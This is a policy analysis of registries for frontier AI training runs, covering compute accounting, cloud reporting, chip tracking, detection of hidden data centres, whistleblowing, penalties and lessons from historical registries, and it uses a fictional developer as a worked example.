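Experiments could account for the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A registry does not list thousands of small experiments, so the accounts need a line for their combined compute. A dishonest company would probably hide an unregistered run in that line, so inspectors should pick some of the largest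 experiments and ask to see the results.

A gap is therefore a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then investigating the site or team more closely, and in extreme cases temporarily shutting down the chips during an inspection.

### What cloud companies can report

Many developers rent their chips from companies that already measure how much they use to bill them. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's tracking of chip owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so reports from these five companies would cover most of it.

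The cloud company's report could be short, giving the customer's legal name and owners, the site, the number of chips and the chip-hours used. The company would not need to look at the customer's code or data. The registry office would compare the list with its own entries and write to large customers that had not filed. Many of these customers would be running finished models rather than training new ones, so officials should expect false alarms like those that followed the comparison of chemical site lists after the explosion in West, Texas.

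The reporting level has to be well below the size of a registrable run. If cloud companies reported only customers that used at least 3.5 million chip-hours, enough for 10^25 FLOP, a developer could rent 1.2 million from each of three companies, 3.6 million in total, without being reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that such splitting will be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. If they all reported to the registry, it could add up each customer's use without revealing any company's customers to its rivals.

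Google and Meta present a different problem because they own many chips and also train models on them. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The law should require these companies to report on their own laboratories as they would on customers.

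*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes that American cloud companies report large jobs that foreign customers run in their data centres. Auditors could later receive anonymised usage reports and send test messages to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

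### Following chips from the factory

Cloud reports leave out developers that buy their own chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and relying less on searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them unrelated to AI, but fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of these chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

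A chip tracking system would require the manufacturer to report each sale, and each owner to report where its chips are and who buys them next. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a government with enough political support could set up such a system within a year, backed by physical inspections. They thought chips that can securely confirm their own location were at least two years away, because current chips probably do not protect their secret keys well enough.

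Inspections of this kind take little work. Suppose a company has moved 5% of the 100,000 chips it says are in a building. If inspectors ask to see 60 of those chips, chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The calculation is the same as for sampled segments of a training run. A missing chip may be away for repair, but the company should have a record of that.

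Chips already in circulation are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million, including smuggled chips, with no known owner.

The largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips, and would surely have fewer, because the untraced chips are unlikely to all be in one place. But an evader would need far fewer. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation 10,000 of them, or 1% of the untraced chips, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

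### Looking for buildings

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always tell officials where it is. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a public database of 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*, the group was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images, and use building permits to fill in the details. A government could presumably use its legal powers to do better, but the owners of these sites were mostly not trying to hide them.

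Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer would see at sites of four sizes. The last two columns give how long each would take to complete a run at 40% utilisation.

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible signs | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
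| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 megawatts. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and they acknowledge relying on a single analysis. If the limit is about right, satellites suit a registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a single site too small for them to find would need more than a month to do that much computation. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a 1,000-chip site that looked like a supermarket could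 complete a registrable run in 29 days, so satellites will become less useful if governments lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to the supplier, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of millions of mid-sized businesses. A regulator could combine the records and send someone to visit suspect buildings, starting with those that have a large steady load and suitable cooling but no declared chips.

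None of these limits accounts for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Hiding a building also tends to require more money and more contractors, so more people might talk about it.

### People who know about the run

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who built the data centres, delivered the chips or paid the bills, many of whom could also report an undeclared run.

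Whistleblowers already do much of the work of finding violations in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Awards are at most 30% of the penalties a tip leads to, so those tips must have contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. A registry office could offer similar rewards, and discourage false allegations by paying only when investigators independently confirm them.

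An employee may not know that a run is unregistered. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff privately read the declarations about their own work and say whether anything is missing. They also suggest having relevant employees regularly visit the inspectors' office, each for the same length of time, so that an employer could not tell who had reported something. For a domestic registry, a confidential telephone line and protection against dismissal might be enough to start with.

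How well this works depends on how many people a run needs. A company could restrict an unregistered run to a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer engineers as AI systems do more of their work, but someone would still have to approve the spending and maintain the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests checking financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and using sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to secret projects. A bank would probably notice an unknown buyer spending $139 million on computing, but not the same payment from a large technology company.

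### Training spread over many sites

Large companies already train models in more than one place. Google used several data centres for its first Gemini models, according to Scher and Thiergart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres with slower connections between them. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run that uses 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build much bigger single sites first.

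A training run spread over several sites should cause little difficulty for a registry when a known company uses its known data centres. The entry can list several addresses, and the accounts can cover the chips at all of them.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that training over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many different people, is a separate matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 2025 research that found start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights, using computers on several continents. Training such a model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^25. The record may have risen since, but on this evidence volunteers were far from a run large enough to register.

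A rich organisation with several medium-sized sites is a more serious concern. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. They argue that a government set on breaking an agreement would accept the extra cost, even if it came to 30%. Each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

*The Closing Window* considers several responses. Governments could monitor smaller clusters, or limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. Internet providers could look for traffic between linked sites, though a competent evader might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for such projects directly. Monitoring smaller clusters is probably the most reliable of these, but it would bring universities and many ordinary businesses under supervision.

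Sceptics think that this can't lead to an acceptable outcome. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling distributed computers in general. The paper accepts that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Mueller's objection is weaker against a registry than against a ban, because a registry is still useful if it covers most large runs, while a single undetected run might defeat the purpose of a ban. Spreading a run over many sites also tends to involve more people, so whistleblowers may still reveal runs that satellites can no longer detect.

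### A government's own companies and a rival state

A domestic regulator can do most of this with ordinary legal powers. It can demand invoices from cloud companies, meter readings from electricity suppliers and sales records from chip dealers, and it can enter buildings and question staff under oath. It does not have to assume that all these people are conspiring with the developer. It can also tolerate fairly large errors in compute accounting if the other records agree.

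Foreign sites are the main limit on these powers. A government can require its own companies to register runs wherever they take place, and can ask their cloud subsidiaries abroad for the same reports. It has little power over a foreign developer that uses foreign chips in a country without a registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the system. This could work while few countries can make such chips, but it would not affect chips already delivered.

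Rival states would need much stronger evidence. The government under suspicion may control the electricity company, close its airspace and threaten anyone who talks. It may also influence the company that designed the chips, so inspectors could not trust the chips' reports about themselves. Of the physical search methods that Koopmanschap and Barten analyse in detail, only satellites work without the other state's cooperation. Rivals would therefore have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, or wait for the secure chips and sensors that Baker and colleagues describe as unfinished.

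If rival states could agree to track every new chip from the factory, no new chips could reach a secret site, so the states would have to search for hidden chips mainly at the start. Better algorithms would still let the owner of a hidden stock train stronger models on it each year.

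## Setting penalties, and building stronger rules on the registry

When officials find an unregistered training run, they need a penalty that would persuade the next developer to register. A large maximum fine is not enough. The FDA could fine clinical trial sponsors more than $15,000 a day for withholding results but had fined nobody by July 2026. In New York, repeated fines did not keep pirate radio stations off the air.

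### Fines measured against a training run

New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.073% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law begins to apply. Merrow Labs, the fictional developer in the specimen entry, pays $80,000 an hour to rent its 20,000 chips, so one day's penalty equals 45 seconds of rent.

The state can add the larger penalties set out in New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), which the attorney general has to seek in court. The original Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), had a higher limit of $10 million. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that legislators cut the limits to a tenth before the law took effect.

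| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Chip rental it would buy Merrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day without a statement | $1,000 | 0.0002% | 45 seconds |
| One year without a statement | $365,000 | 0.073% | 4.6 hours |
| Attorney general, first violation | Up to $1 million | 0.2% | 12.5 hours |
| Attorney general, later violation | Up to $3 million | 0.6% | 1.6 days |
| Original Act, first violation | Up to $10 million | 2% | 5.2 days |
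| Original Act, later violation | Up to $30 million | 6% | 15.6 days |

McKernon and colleagues recommend either a daily fine or a percentage of annual turnover, rising for severe or repeated violations. They think a fixed amount is hard to set when some developers are small academic teams and others are very rich. As a precedent, they cite Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion in 2009, or 4.6% of its turnover, for promoting drugs for uses they weren't registered for.

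A fine set as a percentage of sales grows with the company, but a laboratory that has investors and no sales would owe nothing. The EU's maximum fine avoids this because it never falls below €15 million. A registry could also tie the minimum fine to the cost of the run. If the minimum were 10% of that cost, Merrow would owe at least $9.6 million.

A company tempted to hide a run will also consider its chance of getting caught. If *p* is the chance of a fine, *F* is the amount and *G* is what the company gains from secrecy, hiding the run is a bad bet only when

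*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose keeping a training run secret is worth $5 million to a developer. To deter it, a fine has to exceed $25 million if the chance of being fined is 20%, but only $6.25 million if the chance is 80%. Better detection, through cloud reports or whistleblowers, therefore allows smaller fines. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that New York's attorney general publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September. Whistleblowers must rely on the state to act, because the law gives private parties no right to sue.

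### Halting a run until the developer files

A court order to stop an unregistered run would be a much stronger penalty than New York's fine. Merrow would lose $1.92 million a day on idle chips, but it could end the loss within hours by filing the notice. Few developers in that position would delay filing for long. The penalties in New York's section 1428 are all payments. The proposed second RAISE Act would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, according to StateScoop, though that power concerns danger, not missing paperwork.

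Any ban on unregistered runs creates a risk that officials will treat registration as a licence. If the registry office took five days to issue a run number, the delay would cost Merrow $9.6 million, a tenth of the price of the run. An official who disliked a run could do damage by delaying its number, as Hoover did with radio applications in the 1920s. The registry's software should therefore issue the number as soon as the developer submits a complete form, and officials should check the contents afterwards.

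### Making customers and suppliers check

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. Businesses would have to check that a model is registered before using it, much as American employers must check that new hires may legally work and pharmacies must check that prescriptions come from licensed doctors. The registry would also give developers a digital certificate, similar to the one behind the padlock in a web browser. Customers might get six to twelve months to learn the rule before it applied to them.

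Penalizing customers who use unregistered models would require few government inspectors, since each large customer would have its own reason to ask whether a model is registered. McKernon and colleagues would focus on phone makers, search engines and other businesses, and they consider prosecuting individual users a poor use of public money. However, customers can't check a model that the developer never offers them, or tell whether a registry entry is true.

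A duty on cloud companies would work earlier and would cover internal models. Before renting out more than a set number of chip-hours, Tarn Compute would have to ask Merrow for a run number. Many large customers use chips only to run finished models, so they have no training run to register and could sign a statement saying so instead. The customer would be liable for a false statement. Tarn would be liable only if it had failed to ask or knew the answer was untrue.

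This duty would not affect developers that train on their own chips. The government would have to use fines, court orders or individual liability for those developers.

### Liability for the person who signs

A company's fine comes out of shareholders' money, so a manager may regard it as an ordinary cost, but personal liability is harder to dismiss. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law that required companies to report their owners, allows up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for wilful violations, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). Officials or others who leak the confidential data face up to five years and $250,000. An AI registry could adopt both kinds of penalty, since developers will worry about leaks at least as much as officials worry about missing entries.

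At Merrow, Ines Halloran, the head of training, would sign each entry and be responsible for it. Prosecutors would have to prove that she knew an entry was false or deliberately failed to file one, which is difficult when engineers supply the numbers. If the law punished mistakes, capable people would refuse the job, or companies would give it to someone too junior to know much. Prison also seems too harsh for filing a one-page notice late. It is more suitable for an officer who knowingly hides a run or orders staff to falsify its records.

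### Staff, and room for honest mistakes

A registry of training runs might need surprisingly few people to check its entries. Suppose that 15 developers file 150 entries a year. If a desk check takes one working day, and two inspectors spend two weeks on one run in ten, the office needs

150 + (15 × 2 × 10) = 450 working days

or about two full-time inspectors. Searching for unregistered runs would take more people, and so would enforcement. Even ten specialists costing $500,000 each would add only about $333,000 to each developer's bill, which New York's arrangement for charging costs to developers could cover.

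Finding people with the right skills would be harder. Marc Gilman, the deputy director of New York's registry office, is a technology lawyer who used to head compliance at an AI security company. His background suits a law about disclosure, but someone else would have to judge whether a cluster's logs match its reported compute. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies could "run circles around them". He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had only a few days and limited access.

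Officials also need a fair way to treat mistakes. Treasury OIG reports that officials running the company ownership registry did not aim penalties at people who made innocent mistakes while trying to comply. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts reasonable, good-faith statements about risk and lets developers amend incident reports as they learn more. The daily penalty for false information in a disclosure statement has no such exception, but it stops growing once the company corrects the error.

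A developer that discovers its own mistake should be better off reporting it than keeping quiet. In the example above, with a 20% chance of a $25 million fine, keeping quiet costs the developer $5 million on average. The penalty for a voluntary correction has to be far below that, and for a first honest error it should probably be nothing. The original figure should stay in the record so that officials can spot a developer that repeatedly reports low figures and later corrects them upwards. A correction made after an inspector contacts the developer should not count as voluntary.

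### What followed the older registries

Even perfect compliance with an AI registry would only let governments know which runs exist. Supporters also hope that stronger oversight will follow. The table compares the four older groups of registries on whether it did. Drones have a separate row because their history differs so much from that of crewed aircraft.

| Registry | Share that filed | Main evasion | Checking | Stronger rules that followed | What brought them about |
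|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Among known trials, 88% registered on time and 40% posted results on time | Late, vague or altered entries | Mostly by outside researchers | Duties to post results and protocols | Largely scandals over hidden results |
| Chemical sites (CFATS) | Unknown; one search found 1,056 missing sites, against about 37,000 that had filed | Ignorance, exemptions and stocks below the threshold | At first only at high-risk sites | Security plans and inspections, until 2023 | The regulation that created the registry |
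| Radio stations, 1912 to 1927 | Unknown | Licensed stations changed frequency and power | Files did not show actual use | A commission that could refuse licences | Years of interference that the register could not stop |
| Aircraft | Unknown, probably high | False names, trusts and shell companies | Officials checked forms but seldom facts | Airworthiness licences | The Act that introduced registration |
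| Drones | Unknown; over two million owners had registered by 2021 | Failure to register or broadcast | Radio receivers | Compulsory radio identification | Officials could not identify a drone in flight from a list alone |

Drones are the clearest case of officials building a stronger rule on a registry. In radio, Congress acted because the register had failed. For aircraft and high-risk chemical sites, the same law or regulation created both the registry and the heavier duties, so the registry can't have led to them. Clinical trials are a mixed case, because scandals drove most of the new duties but the existing website gave Congress a place to publish trial results.

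None of these histories shows officials reading the entries, noticing a new danger and asking for more power. The registries were more useful after lawmakers had decided to act, for instance in choosing which chemical sites needed security plans. This evidence suggests that a registry makes later rules easier to apply but does little to prompt them.

### Two registries that governments cut back

Governments can also shrink a registry. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small American companies to report the name, birth date, address and identity document of each person who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, began accepting reports in January 2024. The act covered about 32 million companies, according to Daniel Stark's *The End of Beneficial Ownership Reporting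 for U.S. Companies*, a law firm's article.

Many companies waited to file. PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* said that about 9.5 million reports had been filed by a month before the deadline of 1 January 2025, with a million more arriving each week. Two days into that last month, a federal court in Texas suspended the filing requirement nationwide. The government got the last of the nationwide orders lifted in February 2025, but by then a new president had taken office, and on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies.

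FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every domestic company later that month. The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt any class of company without a vote in Congress if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree that those companies' reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. FinCEN cited the burden on small businesses, which it had estimated at $21.7 billion for the first year's initial reports, or about $680 per company.

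By the end of 2025 the database held more than 16 million reports, of which only about 15,000 came from the foreign companies that still had to file. On 11 August 2026 the government made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already given (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*). State attorneys general have sued and asked the court to stop the deletion (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). The registry had little time to prove useful. FinCEN had opened it to a few federal agencies first and planned to admit state police and banks later.

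Canada's long-gun registry lasted longer. A 1995 law required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, and the government expected fees to cover almost all of the cost. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the cost of the wider firearms programme would pass C$1 billion within about two years. Rural gun owners resented having to register, and many feared it would lead to confiscation. Parliament abolished the registry in 2012 and ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec went to court to keep its share of the records, lost in 2015 and had to start its own registry from scratch.

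Canada abolished its long-gun registry but kept licences for gun owners, which came from the same 1995 law, so registration was easier to abolish than the heavier duty of licensing. A licence stops some people from getting a gun, and voters can understand that benefit more easily than the value of a registry.

The cost argument is much weaker for an AI registry. The Commerce Department estimated that its abandoned scheme would take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $500,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Nor would large numbers of small business owners or hunters campaign against an AI registry. But a few rich companies can also lobby effectively, and a government that sees AI mainly as a race with China may regard even a small requirement as an obstacle.

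### How far the comparison holds for AI

Officials running a registry with 15 filers can telephone every developer, which makes routine compliance easier to achieve than in a registry with thousands. A single missing filer also matters more. If one of 15 developers stays out, the registry is 93% complete, which would be excellent for clinical trials, but the missing company might be training the most dangerous model. With so few entries, statistical tests such as Benford's law would have little data to analyze.

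AI models are also easy to copy. The government can ground an unregistered plane or seize a pirate transmitter, but it cannot use a fine or a court order to recall weights that someone has already copied to another country. Late registration therefore protects the public less with AI models than with aircraft, and later penalties are a poorer substitute for filing on time.

AI rules would also need to change faster than the rules for clinical trials and radio did. Ten years passed between the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov and the one that required results, and radio had its weak register for nearly 15 years. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third of the previous year's amount, as Nesov estimated for 2026, it will fall by a factor of 27 in three years. A compute threshold left unchanged for a decade would be useless long before the decade ended.

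The sample is another weakness. It contains seven registries, including the two that governments cut back, mostly from one country and chosen because good records exist. Lists that officials quietly abandon are studied less. If the drone register is the only one of the seven that led directly to a stronger rule, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 0.4% to 58%, even if the seven had been drawn at random. These cases help us find ways a registry can fail, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of success.

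### Foundation, substitute or back door

Supporters expect people to learn from running a registry how to write and enforce later rules. Hadfield and colleagues predicted that it would build "a nucleus of capacity and expertise" in government, and McKernon and colleagues expect staff to get better at judging companies' safety tests. This seems plausible if staff have to check that the information they receive is accurate. The FAA's registry staff spent decades confirming that forms were complete, and this did not make them good at identifying aircraft owners.

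New York is an early example of how a registry might grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the second RAISE Act at the end of October 2026, before the registration portal had opened. They based their case on recent incidents rather than registry entries, but the new bill could give more work to an office the first Act had already created.

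The bill would require quarterly reports on how much of a company's AI research is automated and a report within 72 hours of a significant increase in that automation or in a model's risk. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including rich laboratories without revenue, which a revenue threshold would miss.

Members of Congress have proposed strong rules without first creating a registry. All three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer could complete 15 five-week runs in that time. A registry could start sooner, and the Secretary could use it to identify runs to halt.

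Critics who want strong rules worry that politicians will pass a registry and stop there. A minister could point to the list whenever anyone asked who was watching AI companies, much as members of Congress told Hoover that the old radio law was working well. McKernon and colleagues reply that a registry is meant to support later regulation and should not stand alone, and they urge governments to keep funding better safety tests in the meantime. The plan is sensible, but no government has to follow it. The risk of stopping at a registry is greatest when a stronger bill has a real chance of passing, because its opponents can then offer a registry as the compromise.

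Companies have the opposite fear, that a registry will lead to excessive regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny that theirs is a "foot in the door" for this. They say that new rules should follow only where evidence shows a clear need, and that early information may let officials solve a problem with a light measure before it requires a heavy one. Yet the same report recommends that governments gradually make safety evaluations a condition of public release, and require them for registration once the methods are good enough. If a model also had to pass those evaluations to be registered, registration would become licensing. Hadfield and colleagues are more open about this possibility, though they add that disclosure and auditing might be enough.

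Canada's experience partly supports both sides of this dispute. In 2020, eight years after Parliament abolished the long-gun registry, the government banned about 1,500 models of firearm. It evidently did not need a list of owners to do so. A list would have made the guns easier to collect, as many owners had feared.

The worry that a registry would substitute for stronger rules is more serious for AI at present. Developers can expect the stronger federal bills with or without a registry, so refusing one would give them little protection. If a registry delayed those bills by even two years, it would do a lot of harm because AI is developing so quickly.

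### Clauses that lead to further duties

Lawmakers can partly address both worries by writing into the registry law how further duties may be added. The simplest way is to set a review date. New York's office can recommend changes to the Act in its annual report, but nobody has to respond. A stronger clause would give the government, say, 90 days to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The review date should not also be an expiry date, because the law could then lapse as the chemical security programme CFATS did when Congress failed to renew it.

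The law should also give officials the power to inspect from the first day, even if they seldom use it early on. If they start without it, they will have to ask for it later, when companies have got used to its absence. The statute should name the power explicitly, to avoid a defeat in court like the FAA's over hobby drones.

Some duties could start automatically when an entry meets a published condition. Suppose the law required an independent audit whenever a developer planned to use a new model to write its own training code. Merrow's amendment of 10 March would have triggered an audit before internal use began on 7 April. Both sides would know the rule in advance, and no official would have to decide whether Merrow deserved suspicion. Merrow could try to avoid the audit by describing the use vaguely, so the form should ask specific yes-or-no questions.

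Inspection results could also trigger duties. If inspectors found serious errors in two or more of 15 randomly chosen entries, the law could require audits of every entry the following year. A sample this small could trigger audits by chance. Even if only 5% of all entries contained serious errors, inspectors would have about a 17% chance of finding two or more. Developers would then pay for a year of unnecessary audits, which is probably acceptable if the audits are short.

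Other clauses would protect the registry from being emptied. The power to exempt companies should cover small or low-risk developers but not a whole country's industry. Entries should stay in the archive for a fixed period even if the government later exempts the company that filed them. The Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company closes, but the Treasury has still announced a mass deletion.

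To reassure developers, the law could let officials add questions to the form by regulation but require new legislation before they could refuse a run. It should also provide that past registration gives no right to future approval, as Congress did for radio wavelengths in 1926. Merrow would then know that filing in February 2027 would not commit it to a licence or exempt it from needing one later.
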